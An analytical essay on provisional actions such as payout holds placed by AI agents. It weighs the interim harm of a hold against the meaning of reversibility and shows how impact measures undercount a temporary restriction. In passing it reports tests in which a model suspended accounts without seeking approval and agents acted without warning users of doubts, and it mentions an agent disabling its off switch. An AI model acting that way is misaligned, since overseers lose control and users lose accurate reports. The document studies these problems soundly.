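# Provisional actions that can be undone but do harm in the meantime

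## What provisional actions are and why they raise a problem

A provisional action, such as a suspension, hold or freeze, is a step that someone takes before the facts are clear and means to confirm or lift later. For example, a medical board may suspend a doctor's licence while it investigates a complaint, or a bank may freeze an account after a series of unusual transfers. Whoever takes the step is acting on suspicion and can truthfully say that nothing final has happened.

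A provisional action can harm the person affected even if it is later lifted. A doctor who cannot practise for three months loses three months of income, and some patients will have found another doctor by the time the board drops the complaint. The interim loss is what a person loses between the start of a provisional action and its lifting, and it need not be money. *Right-to-Act* (2026), a proposal for checks that an AI system must pass before it acts, uses the suspension of an online account as a case study and lists access, reputation, business continuity and sometimes legal rights among the things that a suspension affects.

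### Undoing the act and undoing its consequences

Undoing the act means lifting the hold, which is usually easy. Microsoft sells security software that automatically suspends a user's account when an attacker seems to have taken it over, so that the attacker cannot misuse the mailbox or move on to other machines. According to Microsoft's instructions, staff can re-enable the account from a control panel once they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating.

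Undoing the consequences would mean putting the account's owner where they would have been if the suspension had never happened, and no control panel can do that. If the owner missed a week of work, someone might pay them for it, but they would still have lost the week.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, turn this into a rule that designers should describe "undo" by its consequences, not only by the command the software runs. They point out that reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a software release, and that cancelling an operation does not remove data it has already copied. In both examples, the undo command leaves some effect in place elsewhere. Holds are in one way a harder case, because even when a hold is lifted successfully and leaves nothing behind, the person cannot get back the days it lasted.

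A definition of reversibility can leave this loss out. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, defines the reversibility of a decision as the reciprocal of the direct cost of going back. A footnote excludes the opportunity cost of having been away. For example, the cost of returning a developed park to nature includes demolishing the buildings and replanting the trees, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses have to leave. This is reasonable for an essay that asks whether a movement is closing off its future options. But by this measure, a hold that takes one click to lift is almost completely reversible, no matter how much income is lost while it is in place.

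### A seller on a marketplace

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent to screen its sellers and lets the agent hold a seller's payouts when something looks wrong. An honest seller earns 200 dollars a day. Under a full hold, the seller has no money to buy stock or ship orders, so all of that income is lost, not just delayed. A fraudulent seller costs buyers 600 dollars a day until someone stops the fraud. The two can look alike to the agent at first. The marketplace's staff can tell them apart, but their review takes 10 days.

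The figures are invented, but the predicament is real. *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a seller who faced two weeks of fake orders, refund demands and counterfeit complaints. Amazon reinstated the listing, then blocked the entire account three days later. The seller seems to have been the target of the abuse rather than its source, so a bad pattern around an account may be someone else's doing.

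### Agents, overseers and why the question is pressing now

An AI agent is software that can plan and carry out tasks with limited human oversight. This is close to the description the Financial Stability Board, an international standard setter for finance, used in a June report covered in Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Card companies were automatically declining payments by fixed rules long before agents existed, but an agent does more of the job. Given the right tools, it can read a seller's order history, ask the seller for an explanation, judge the reply and place the hold without any human involvement.

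An overseer is a person or body with authority to approve, stop or reverse what an AI agent does, so someone who can only read the log afterwards is not an overseer. Staff at Lloyds Banking Group are overseers in this sense. According to Scottish Financial News' *Bank of Scotland deploys agentic AI to shield customers from fraud*, agents there check identities and assess the risk of a scam while a customer is on the phone, and staff can override the agents' suggestions and remain accountable for the outcome. Different people may have the power to place a hold and to lift it. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, includes "containments" that cut off some or all of a user's access when the system detects signs of risk. Users can end some containments by passing a challenge, but others last until the security team lifts them, perhaps after interviewing the user and the user's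 manager.

Software already takes steps of this kind. Microsoft describes detections that disable compromised accounts and revoke their logged-in sessions without waiting for a person. Banks seem to be moving more carefully. CommBank (2026) has deployed an agent that looks for new fraud patterns in payments data and generates rules to help intercept them, so it affects individual payments only through those rules. Letting an agent act on payments directly would be a small change, because an agent with access to a payout system can hold a payout as easily as it can look one up.

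Whether an agent asks before acting can depend on something as incidental as which model it uses. In a test in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), two models worked on the same moderation task from a summary that left out a key restriction. One asked for approval before suspending five linked accounts, while the other suspended them without asking.

The obvious safeguard is human approval, which some designs require. The system in *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) watches a computer network for intruders and recommends countermeasures, but it changes nothing on the network until a human operator clicks to approve. In tests, the median time from detecting a threat to the operator's approval was 6.3 seconds. If operators approved actions that quickly in daily use, they probably wouldn't be considering what the owner of a disabled account stands to lose.

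In October the Financial Stability Board issued final guidance that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped a draft recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". For example, an agent whose only goal is to reduce fraud losses could do very well by placing holds on everyone.

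A natural policy is to let agents take reversible steps freely and make them ask before irreversible ones. Shi and DiFranzo similarly recommend concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are difficult to reverse, and demanding more evidence and independent review the less repairable the action is. Under such a policy, whether the agent may place a hold without asking depends on how the marketplace classifies it. If the marketplace classifies the hold by the act itself, the agent may place it freely, since staff can lift it in a moment. If it classifies the hold by its consequences, the agent needs a person's approval, because nobody can give back ten days of lost trading. An agent that screens a very large number of sellers will apply its designers' choice many times a day.

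The seller also never asked for the agent. The marketplace gave the agent its powers, but the seller needs a remedy if it errs. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agent systems and found that 40 clearly described the tools through which an agent acts. Only 2 clearly described a way to recover from a bad action, and only 1 clearly described a way for someone to challenge it. That one was a general work on design and did not describe an agent in operation. One person did most of the coding, and the sample favoured detailed documents. The companies may also have safeguards they do not publish, but an honest seller can only use an appeal route they can find.

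### The harm of waiting

Holds can hurt honest people, but waiting until the marketplace finishes its review can also do harm that nobody can undo. PYMNTS's *Banks Deploy AI to Chase Stolen Funds After Instant Payments Clear* reports that stolen money is usually already moving through a chain of accounts by the time a bank identifies the fraud. Authorised push payment fraud, in which a swindler talks the victim into making the transfer, cost people in the UK 576.4 million pounds in a year, up 19% on the year before. Similarly, in a computer intrusion, an attacker with one stolen password uses it to reach the next machine, and a longer investigation gives the attacker more time to do so.

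Waiting can seem safe even when it does harm, as *Right-to-Act* shows. In its case study, an AI system proposes to disable an account immediately because of repeated automated flags, a resemblance to known malicious patterns, earlier suspicious activity and a high confidence score. The paper proposes that no score, however high, should make up for a missing requirement. If a requirement fails, the system should defer, escalate to a person or request more information, all of which the paper classes as controlled forms of non-action. This scheme is plainly better for an honest account holder. On the marketplace, though, deferring lets the fraudulent seller keep trading, which exposes buyers to fraud in the meantime.

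Better detection reduces the problem but does not remove it. On network records that included staged attacks, about 9 in every 100 alarms from Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system were false (a precision of 0.91), and the system missed about 13 in every 100 attacks (a recall of 0.87). Requiring stronger evidence before each alarm usually spares some innocent people but lets more attacks through.

The two harms also fall on different people, which makes them hard to weigh against each other. Under a wrongful hold (a hold on someone who did not do what the marketplace suspected), an honest seller loses sales to protect buyers they have never met. If the agent waits and the seller turns out to be a fraud, buyers lose money because the agent was trying to be fair to the seller. The marketplace is not neutral between them, because fraud brings it refunds and angry customers, while an honest seller's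 lost sales cost it only a little commission, which it may not notice.

### Three bodies of work

Three groups of people have thought hard about matters close to this one, each with a different question in mind.

Researchers in AI safety developed impact measures, which are formulas that penalise an AI agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. They assumed that whoever writes down a goal will forget to mention most of what they care about. If a robot is told to carry a box across the room by the quickest route, and the instruction doesn't mention the vase in the way, the robot may well knock the vase over. The researchers wanted a penalty that would prevent side effects like this without anyone having to list the vase. The damage is clear in this case because the vase stays broken. It is much less obvious when a seller's account stops working for ten days and is then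 restored, and a formula may or may not register it.

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for far longer. A court case or an official inquiry takes time, and the final decision may come too late to help the person who wins. The law of interim measures developed to settle what should happen in the meantime, and who should bear the risk of a mistake before anyone knows who is right. Judges have given written reasons in cases where people suffered real losses, so the arguments on each side are on record. They could also give each case more attention than anyone can give every seller on a large marketplace.

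The companies that run marketplaces, social networks and payment services have had to work at that scale from early on. They need to stop abuse quickly across a huge number of accounts, with incomplete information and a limited staff to hear appeals. They have placed more of these holds than anyone else. Their rules, and whatever figures they publish on error and delay in account suspensions, show what they have learned. Companies often don't explain in their rules why the rules are fair, and they don't have to.

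### Two kinds of legal interim measure

Lawyers use "interim measure" for two things that are easily confused. The first is a measure that an authority imposes on someone, as when a regulator suspends a licence or orders a firm to stop selling a product until tests are complete. The authority generally acts to protect the public, and the person under the measure wants it lifted. The second is a measure that a court grants to protect someone until judgment. The person seeking it has to persuade a judge that they need it. An injunction orders a party to do something or, more often, to refrain from it, and a stay temporarily stops a decision from taking effect.

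Both kinds can occur in a single dispute. The doctor whose board has suspended her licence may ask a court to stay the suspension, and if the court agrees, one interim measure blocks another. The court may require the doctor to show that she will suffer serious harm if she has to wait for the judgment. That test is for her request and does little to establish how strong the board's evidence had to be before it suspended her. Applying it to the board puts the burden on the wrong party. Courts, like authorities, can also impose losses through interim measures. An injunction that keeps a factory's product off the market costs the factory money every day, and the factory may still win the case.

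The hold on the seller's payouts resembles the suspended licence because the marketplace acts on its own suspicion, against the seller and for the sake of the buyers. If the seller obtained a court order releasing the payouts until the dispute was over, that order would be a protective measure. But a marketplace is a private company acting under a contract, so the rules that bind a licensing board apply to it mostly by analogy.

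## What it means for an action to be reversible

A marketplace that lets its agent take reversible steps without asking has to decide which steps are reversible. Researchers have defined reversibility in several ways, and the hold on the seller's payouts is perfectly reversible under some definitions but hard to reverse under others. The definitions differ mainly on what someone has to restore and whether the time between the action and its reversal counts.

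### Getting back to the earlier state

The most exact definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state of the world as the set of facts that are true in it. An action deletes some facts and adds others, so performing action *a* in state *s* produces the state

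a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is *s* without the deleted facts and with the added ones. The action is reversible if some sequence of further actions, a reverse plan, leads from a[s] back to exactly *s*. The paper concentrates on a stricter version, uniform reversibility, in which a single reverse plan has to work from every state in a chosen set. Planners care about this because an irreversible action can lead to a dead end from which the goal is out of reach. A planner that has to act before it has finished planning can therefore take reversible actions safely, at least as far as reaching the goal is concerned.

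Placing the hold deletes the fact that the seller's payouts are on, and lifting the hold adds it back. Lifting the hold is a one-step reverse plan that works for every seller, so the hold is as reversible as an action can be.

Adding more facts to the description doesn't change this. Suppose the marketplace also records the days on which the seller traded. The hold still counts as reversible, because the definition applies the reverse plan in the state directly after the hold, before any days have passed. To capture the loss, someone would have to model each day that passes under the hold as an event. The hold and the ten days together would then be irreversible, because no later action can add trading to days that have already passed.

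Recent papers on AI agents mostly build on the same idea. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users change their instructions halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes:

- idempotent actions, which only read information
- reversible actions, which have an exact inverse
- compensable actions, which have no exact inverse but allow an acceptable follow-up, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee
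- irreversible actions

One of their examples of an exact inverse is setting and unsetting a flag, and in software a payout hold may be little more than a flag. They note that nobody can recover the time an agent has spent, and they leave it out of the state because it doesn't affect which steps to roll back. This is sensible when the agent and its user are the ones who lose time, but during a payout hold it is the seller who does.

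*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classes with a score between 0 and 1. An expert writes down in advance which tool undoes which and how confident they are in each pairing. An action with an exact inverse gets that confidence as its score, a compensable one loses a fraction for what the follow-up doesn't cover, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. If the expert lists "lift hold" as the exact inverse of "place hold", with full confidence, the hold scores 1 and goes through. If the expert instead treats lifting as a remedy that leaves 30% of the harm in place, the hold scores 0.7 and the system blocks it. Whether the agent can place a hold on a seller therefore depends on a judgement the expert made before the agent looked at any seller.

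Kang and colleagues point out that the score measures recoverability, not overall safety. Their results were mixed even on ordinary task performance. In simulated customer service, the system raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and stronger models often did worse with it.

The definition in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* counts only the direct cost of going back, and it allows for degrees. When going back is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. The seller's hold is almost fully reversible, and it is as reversible on the hundredth day as on the first.

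### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) comes closest to a definition that would account for the seller's loss. It assigns each action an agent might take to one of five classes and suggests a rule for each class on when the agent may act alone.

| Class | When an action belongs to it | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
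| R1, restorable | The agent can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access or availability | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Never act alone |

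Restoring the earlier state exactly requires three things. There must be a full record of that state. Whoever took the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The seller's hold easily meets the condition about records, since the marketplace has a record that payouts were on. It meets the condition about authority only if the agent may lift holds as well as place them, and many designers would reserve lifting for staff. It fails the condition about outsiders almost immediately, because the seller notices the hold and stops buying stock. Because the hold changes the seller's access to money, it also falls under R3, and the agent would have to ask every time. That seems about right for a ten-day hold, but a ten-minute hold would also be R3, because the classes don't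 take duration into account.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Their registry, drafted with AI assistance, labels 333 of the tools R0, 115 R4 and only 31 R1 (restorable). One of them then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, leaving 2 unrated for lack of evidence. The reviewer's ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher (harder to undo) for 67 and were lower for 6. The disagreement was greatest over R1, as the sample included all 31 R1 tools and the reviewer kept that label for only 1.

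This suggests that people apply the label "restorable" more easily than they can defend it. It does not show which set of labels is right. For 139 of the 148 tools, the reviewer approved an AI's proposed ratings in batches, so the review was hardly an independent check.

In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else later edited a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this brought back the original file and erased the other person's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved that work, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, which counts as a complete reversal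 under the planning definition, but it also destroyed the new row.

These were small tests on made-up files and databases, and none involved taking away anyone's access. Waghmare and Sufi also don't show that their classes reduce harm or the number of approvals people have to give. When they replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, a version of their system that also watches for data leaks would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. They acknowledge that an action they class as compensable may do real damage, or take up someone's time, before any compensation arrives. They don't think having an undo command is enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

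### Restoration and compensation

If a database transaction turns out to be a mistake and other transactions have already used its results, restoring the old values means undoing those transactions too, then the ones that depended on them, and so on. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long job into a series of smaller transactions. If they don't all finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the part that went through.

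In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) explain compensation with the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop may give a refund or store credit. It also has to decide whether to cancel the order it placed with its supplier to replace the goods, and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list. None of this puts the shop back where it was before the sale. They judge the result by comparing it with a hypothetical history in which the sale never happened but everyone else's transactions did, and they accept that the two may not match.

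Undoing an action can mean restoring the state before it or producing the state that would have existed without it. When staff lift the hold on the honest seller's account, the account is just as it was on the day the agent placed the hold. Without the hold, the seller would have earned another 2,000 dollars by then (ten days at 200 dollars a day). Restoration means returning to the earlier state, so it doesn't make up for that loss.

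Compensation, in the sense that matters to the seller, means giving something of value for a loss that nobody restores. It could cover the seller's loss, but a marketplace that only lifts the hold has given nothing. Database researchers use the word more broadly, for any follow-up step that cleans up after a mistake, so lifting the hold might count in their usage. Courts have their own tests for whether 2,000 dollars would be enough.

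Research on recovery for AI agents has mostly pursued restoration. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) separates correcting an agent's information from restoring the surroundings it has changed, because learning of a mistake does not repair it. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent and its environment to an earlier checkpoint while keeping a memory of what went wrong. Methods like these suit files and sandboxes, where a checkpoint can capture everything that matters, but no checkpoint includes the seller's customers. Even restoration gets little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

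*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate software through the screen. Before a rollback, the system shows the user which steps it would restore and which effects it cannot make up for automatically, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". A marketplace could similarly show the lost days of trading next to the button that lifts a hold.

### A bucket of water

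Whether something has been restored depends on what people care about. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot whose quickest route runs through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands in the way, and the robot would kick it into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people only want a bucketful of water, anyone can refill the bucket from the pool. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the water takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from a dead husband's last bath, refilling the bucket can't replace it. Armstrong thinks almost every action is irreversible if one looks closely enough. We call an action reversible when we can return to a state so similar that we don't care about the difference.

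He adds that the robot can't always go round to be safe, because every action does irreparable damage by some possible standard, and a robot that avoided all such damage would do nothing.

A researcher posting as TurnTrout, who had proposed an impact measure of his own, replied that the example missed the measure's purpose. He wanted it to stop an agent from taking power away from people, and literal reversibility mattered little for that. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, thought the core of Armstrong's objection was that a measure with no information about human values would penalise kicking a precious bucket and a worthless one equally. She suggested giving more weight to the things people value, and inferring what those are from how people have already arranged the world. Armstrong agreed, since he had claimed only that such measures need some information about human preferences, not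 all of it.

Two others tried to do without preferences. One, michaelcohen, proposed considering the cost of recreating the contents, which gives an expensive salt mixture more protection than a cheap one. Donald Hobson proposed considering later effects. If the water is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode when the salts are wrong, refilling the bucket from the pool has not reversed the kick. I think both proposals handle the industrial bucket well, but neither gives much protection to the bathwater, which is cheap to replace with similar water and has no large effects.

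The seller's case is easier than the bathwater case. The marketplace may see the account as fully restored once payouts are switched back on, even though the seller was counting on ten days of trade. But lost income can be measured in money and has visible effects, so even a measure that uses no information about this particular seller could register it. The designers only have to include the seller's earnings among the things they compare.

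People can also disagree about what counts as a good recovery in the same case. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,150 judgements on pairs of plans for repairing harm that a computer-using agent had done. Two people rated 150 of the pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans and marked down comprehensive ones. But they were judging invented scenarios in which they had lost nothing, and an honest seller who had really lost something might well prefer the comprehensive plan.

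### From reversibility to lighter scrutiny

The argument for letting agents place holds freely goes roughly as follows:

1. The marketplace can lift a hold.
2. So it can correct a mistaken hold.
3. So a hold needs less scrutiny than a step that nobody can undo.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) states as a general principle that reversible harms "are more tolerable because they can be corrected". It rates financial and occupational harm as mostly reversible, because restitution, a new job, insurance or welfare can repair it.

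The marketplace can lift a hold, but "correct" could mean two things here. If correcting a mistaken hold just means lifting it, the second line repeats the first and gives no reason to relax. If it means repairing the harm to the seller, that would be a reason to relax, but lifting the hold doesn't repair the harm. The argument seems to work because the act is easy to undo and the reader assumes the consequences are too. The taxonomy's rating of financial harm has a similar gap, since restitution repairs a loss only if somebody pays it.

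By this standard, arguably nothing is reversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that because time runs in one direction, every loss is irreversible in a sense. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a five-year delay to an oil project is a loss of the same kind. He reasonably finds this sense of the word unhelpful. An agent that asks a seller to confirm an address also uses up time the seller will never get back, but that takes two minutes, while the hold costs 2,000 dollars. The amount of scrutiny should depend on the size of the interim loss, which the designers can estimate but which the label "reversible" does not include. Shi and DiFranzo allow for this when they suggest that automated checks may be enough for actions that are both reversible and low-stakes, though the second condition is easy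 to forget.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents also act more readily when they can undo an action. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation, where the search displayed one matching reservation but reported that there were two. The researchers propose that an agent with an unsettled doubt may still act if it tells the user about the doubt while there is time to undo the action. To test this, they told 13 agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to reverse it. Agents that had previously held back now acted more often, but of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Without that warning, the user might not know there was anything to undo. This was a single test, and it did not include the newest models.

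The argument for lighter scrutiny is still partly right, because a reversible step limits the worst case. If the agent permanently closed the honest seller's account, the seller would lose 200 dollars a day, or 73,000 dollars in the first year. A hold that ends with the ten-day review limits the loss to 2,000 dollars. If the agent does nothing and the seller is a fraud, buyers lose 6,000 dollars in those ten days. An agent that has to act before anyone knows whether the seller is honest therefore has good reason to choose a hold over closure, and designers have good reason to require more evidence for closure.

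Economists would say the hold has option value, because it keeps both outcomes available until the marketplace knows more. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the same reasoning in environmental law, where it can make sense to pay a premium to preserve the status quo while new information comes in. But *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* points out that being able to reverse a decision is worth nothing to someone who has no way of learning more. This reasoning therefore justifies a hold only while someone is investigating. If the seller's case sits in a queue for 30 days, the loss grows to 6,000 dollars, and the marketplace learns nothing for most of that time.

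The limit also applies to each hold separately. If an agent screens 100,000 honest sellers and wrongly holds 1 in 100 of them, the sellers together lose $2 million, even though no single hold costs more than $2,000. Lighter scrutiny of each hold would probably raise that total. In Sunstein's environmental cases, the public both pays the premium and gets the protection. Here the honest seller pays to protect the marketplace and its buyers, unless the marketplace compensates them.

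## How impact measures count a temporary restriction

If a hold should get more scrutiny when the interim loss is larger, the agent needs a way to measure that loss. Impact measures quantify an agent's side effects, but if designers describe the seller's account in the most obvious way, the best-known measures give a ten-day hold and a hundred-day hold the same penalty, at or near zero.

### Reward minus a penalty

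Most impact measures start from the agent's reward for its task and subtract something for the changes it makes along the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(s, a) − β · d(x; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *x* is the state that the action leads to. The baseline *b* is the state that *x* is compared with, usually the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing (though "doing nothing" is hard to define). The deviation measure *d* is the distance between *x* and *b*, and β is the weight on that distance.

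If a vase is in the robot's way, the penalty for breaking it should outweigh the few seconds saved, so the robot goes around it. If the robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. A flat ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but the robot could not make the omelette.

Designers have to find a β in the range where the agent is both useful and careful. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna suggested starting with a β so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. She called this ad hoc and said that lowering β too much in one step could skip that range.

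### Three measures of deviation

The simplest deviation measure asks how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and the discount γ is a number no greater than 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never get there. The unreachability penalty is then

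d(x; b) = 1 − R(x; b)

If γ is 1, the number of steps needed to get back makes no difference, and the measure penalizes only changes that the agent might be unable to reverse. If γ is 0.99, each step lowers reachability by about 1%, so the measure also penalizes reversible changes.

This penalty can never exceed 1, and one broken vase is enough to reach that maximum. An agent that has already broken a vase therefore has no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent might want to reach, not just the baseline:

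d(x; b) = the average over all states *s* of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage. The "max" means the agent is penalized for states that become harder to reach and gets no credit for states that become easier to reach.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their measure, attainable utility, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand in for other things the agent might one day have to do. Averaged over the set, the penalty is

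d(x; b) = the average over auxiliary rewards *r* of |V_r(b) − V_r(x)|

where V_r(x) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under *r* if it started from *x*. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward for arriving at each state.

The vertical bars make the penalty count gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that disables its own off switch can do more than one that lets people shut it down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch.

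### Tests in small worlds, and later work

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of a few squares. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere the agent can still move it. The unreachability penalty failed this test because the agent ends up on the far side of the box either way and cannot restore the exact starting position. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the longer route.

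Turner and colleagues used five tests, including one with an off switch and one with a vase on a conveyor belt. Attainable utility passed all five. Relative reachability, in its original form, failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt tests, but they expected it to pass if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. Attainable utility's auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour in one test. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied the method to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects.

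In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) looked for a firmer basis for the formulas, which had come from intuition. They argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If the agent breaks a vase now, for example, it can't put flowers in it next week. Rewarding the agent for its ability to complete unknown future tasks gives it the same incentives as relative reachability, at least when outcomes don't depend on chance.

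*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents during evaluation. One method simulates the tools to reveal risky actions without doing damage. Impact measures are still in use, though. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a version of attainable utility one of five ranked objectives for an agent that people can correct. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models.

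### What a hold costs the agent

Suppose the marketplace describes the seller's account only by whether payouts are on or off. Each step is one day, and the agent can lift a hold in one step. The baseline is the state with payouts on.

Without discounting, reachability is 1 because the agent can certainly get back to the baseline. The penalty for placing a hold is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for doing nothing.

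With a discount of 0.99, reachability is 0.99 and the penalty for placing the hold is 0.01. The penalty is the same whether the hold lasts a day or a year, because N is the number of steps the agent would need to lift the hold and doesn't depend on how long the agent leaves it in place.

Relative reachability halves the penalty because it counts increases in reachability as zero. The hold lowers the reachability of "payouts on" from 1 to 0.99 and raises that of "payouts off" from 0.99 to 1, so the average penalty over the two states is 0.005.

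Attainable utility can undercount the harm even when designers choose an auxiliary reward that matters to the seller. Suppose they choose the seller's income, at 200 dollars a day. With payouts on, the most the agent could collect under this reward is 200 / (1 − 0.99) = 20,000 dollars. With payouts off, it is 19,800 dollars. The difference is 200 dollars, or one day's income, even if the hold lasts ten days and costs the seller 2,000. This is because V_r measures what the agent could collect if it pursued *r* as well as it can from now on, and an agent trying to maximise the seller's income would lift the hold straight away.

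If only staff can lift a hold, after their ten-day review, undoing it takes ten steps and the unreachability penalty rises to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096. The seller loses the same ten days either way, but the penalty is almost ten times as large as when the agent can lift the hold itself. Letting the agent lift its own holds would therefore reduce its penalty for placing them, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

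The figures also assume that the agent is penalized only once, when it places the hold. That is true under the baseline that Turner and colleagues introduced, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in modified form in a later version of their paper. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, the agent receives the 0.01 penalty again for every day the hold lasts. The total penalty then reflects the hold's duration, but this baseline can create bad incentives of its own.

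The more recent *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) leaves the same gap. It proposes pricing an agent's actions as an insurer might, but only those with side effects. It excludes changes that the agent alone can reverse freely and instantly, within agreed limits on time and cost, so a hold that the agent can lift with one command might go unpriced.

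### Putting the lost sales into the state

The penalties are small partly because the description of the account leaves out what the seller loses. If the marketplace also recorded how many days the seller has traded, reachability would be 0 after one day under the hold, because no later action can add trading to a day that has passed. The unreachability penalty would then rise from 0.01 to its maximum of 1.

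That is no more useful to an agent choosing between holds, because a one-day hold and a hundred-day hold now both get a penalty of 1, just as breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability can distinguish the two. Suppose a season lasts 100 days, the seller trades every day that payouts are on, and the measure counts only the 101 possible final totals, from 0 to 100 days traded. If a hold covers the first ten days, the seller can no longer reach the totals from 91 to 100, all of which would have been reachable without it. The penalty, without discounting, is 10/101, or about 0.10. For a one-day hold, it is about 0.01. The formula can therefore reflect the interim loss, but only if someone has included days of trading in the description.

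### Whose options the measures count

All of these measures compare what the agent can do after acting with what it could have done otherwise. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes attainable utility and the future-task method for protecting the agent's own options.

Turner and colleagues had a good reason for this. They imagined designers who give a robot a flawed goal, then notice the mistake and correct it. The correction is useless if the robot has already wrecked the equipment it needs for the right goal, so the robot should keep its options open for the designers' sake. This often benefits other people too, since if the robot breaks a vase, nobody else can put flowers in it either. If a hold drove the seller out of business for good, the agent would probably lose some options as well, and the measure would count that loss.

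During a temporary hold, though, the agent loses almost none of its options, because it can turn payouts on or off at any time, while the seller can only wait. Suppose a second marketplace lets sellers end a hold themselves by uploading an identity document. Its sellers are far better off, yet the unreachability penalty for a hold is 0.01 on both marketplaces.

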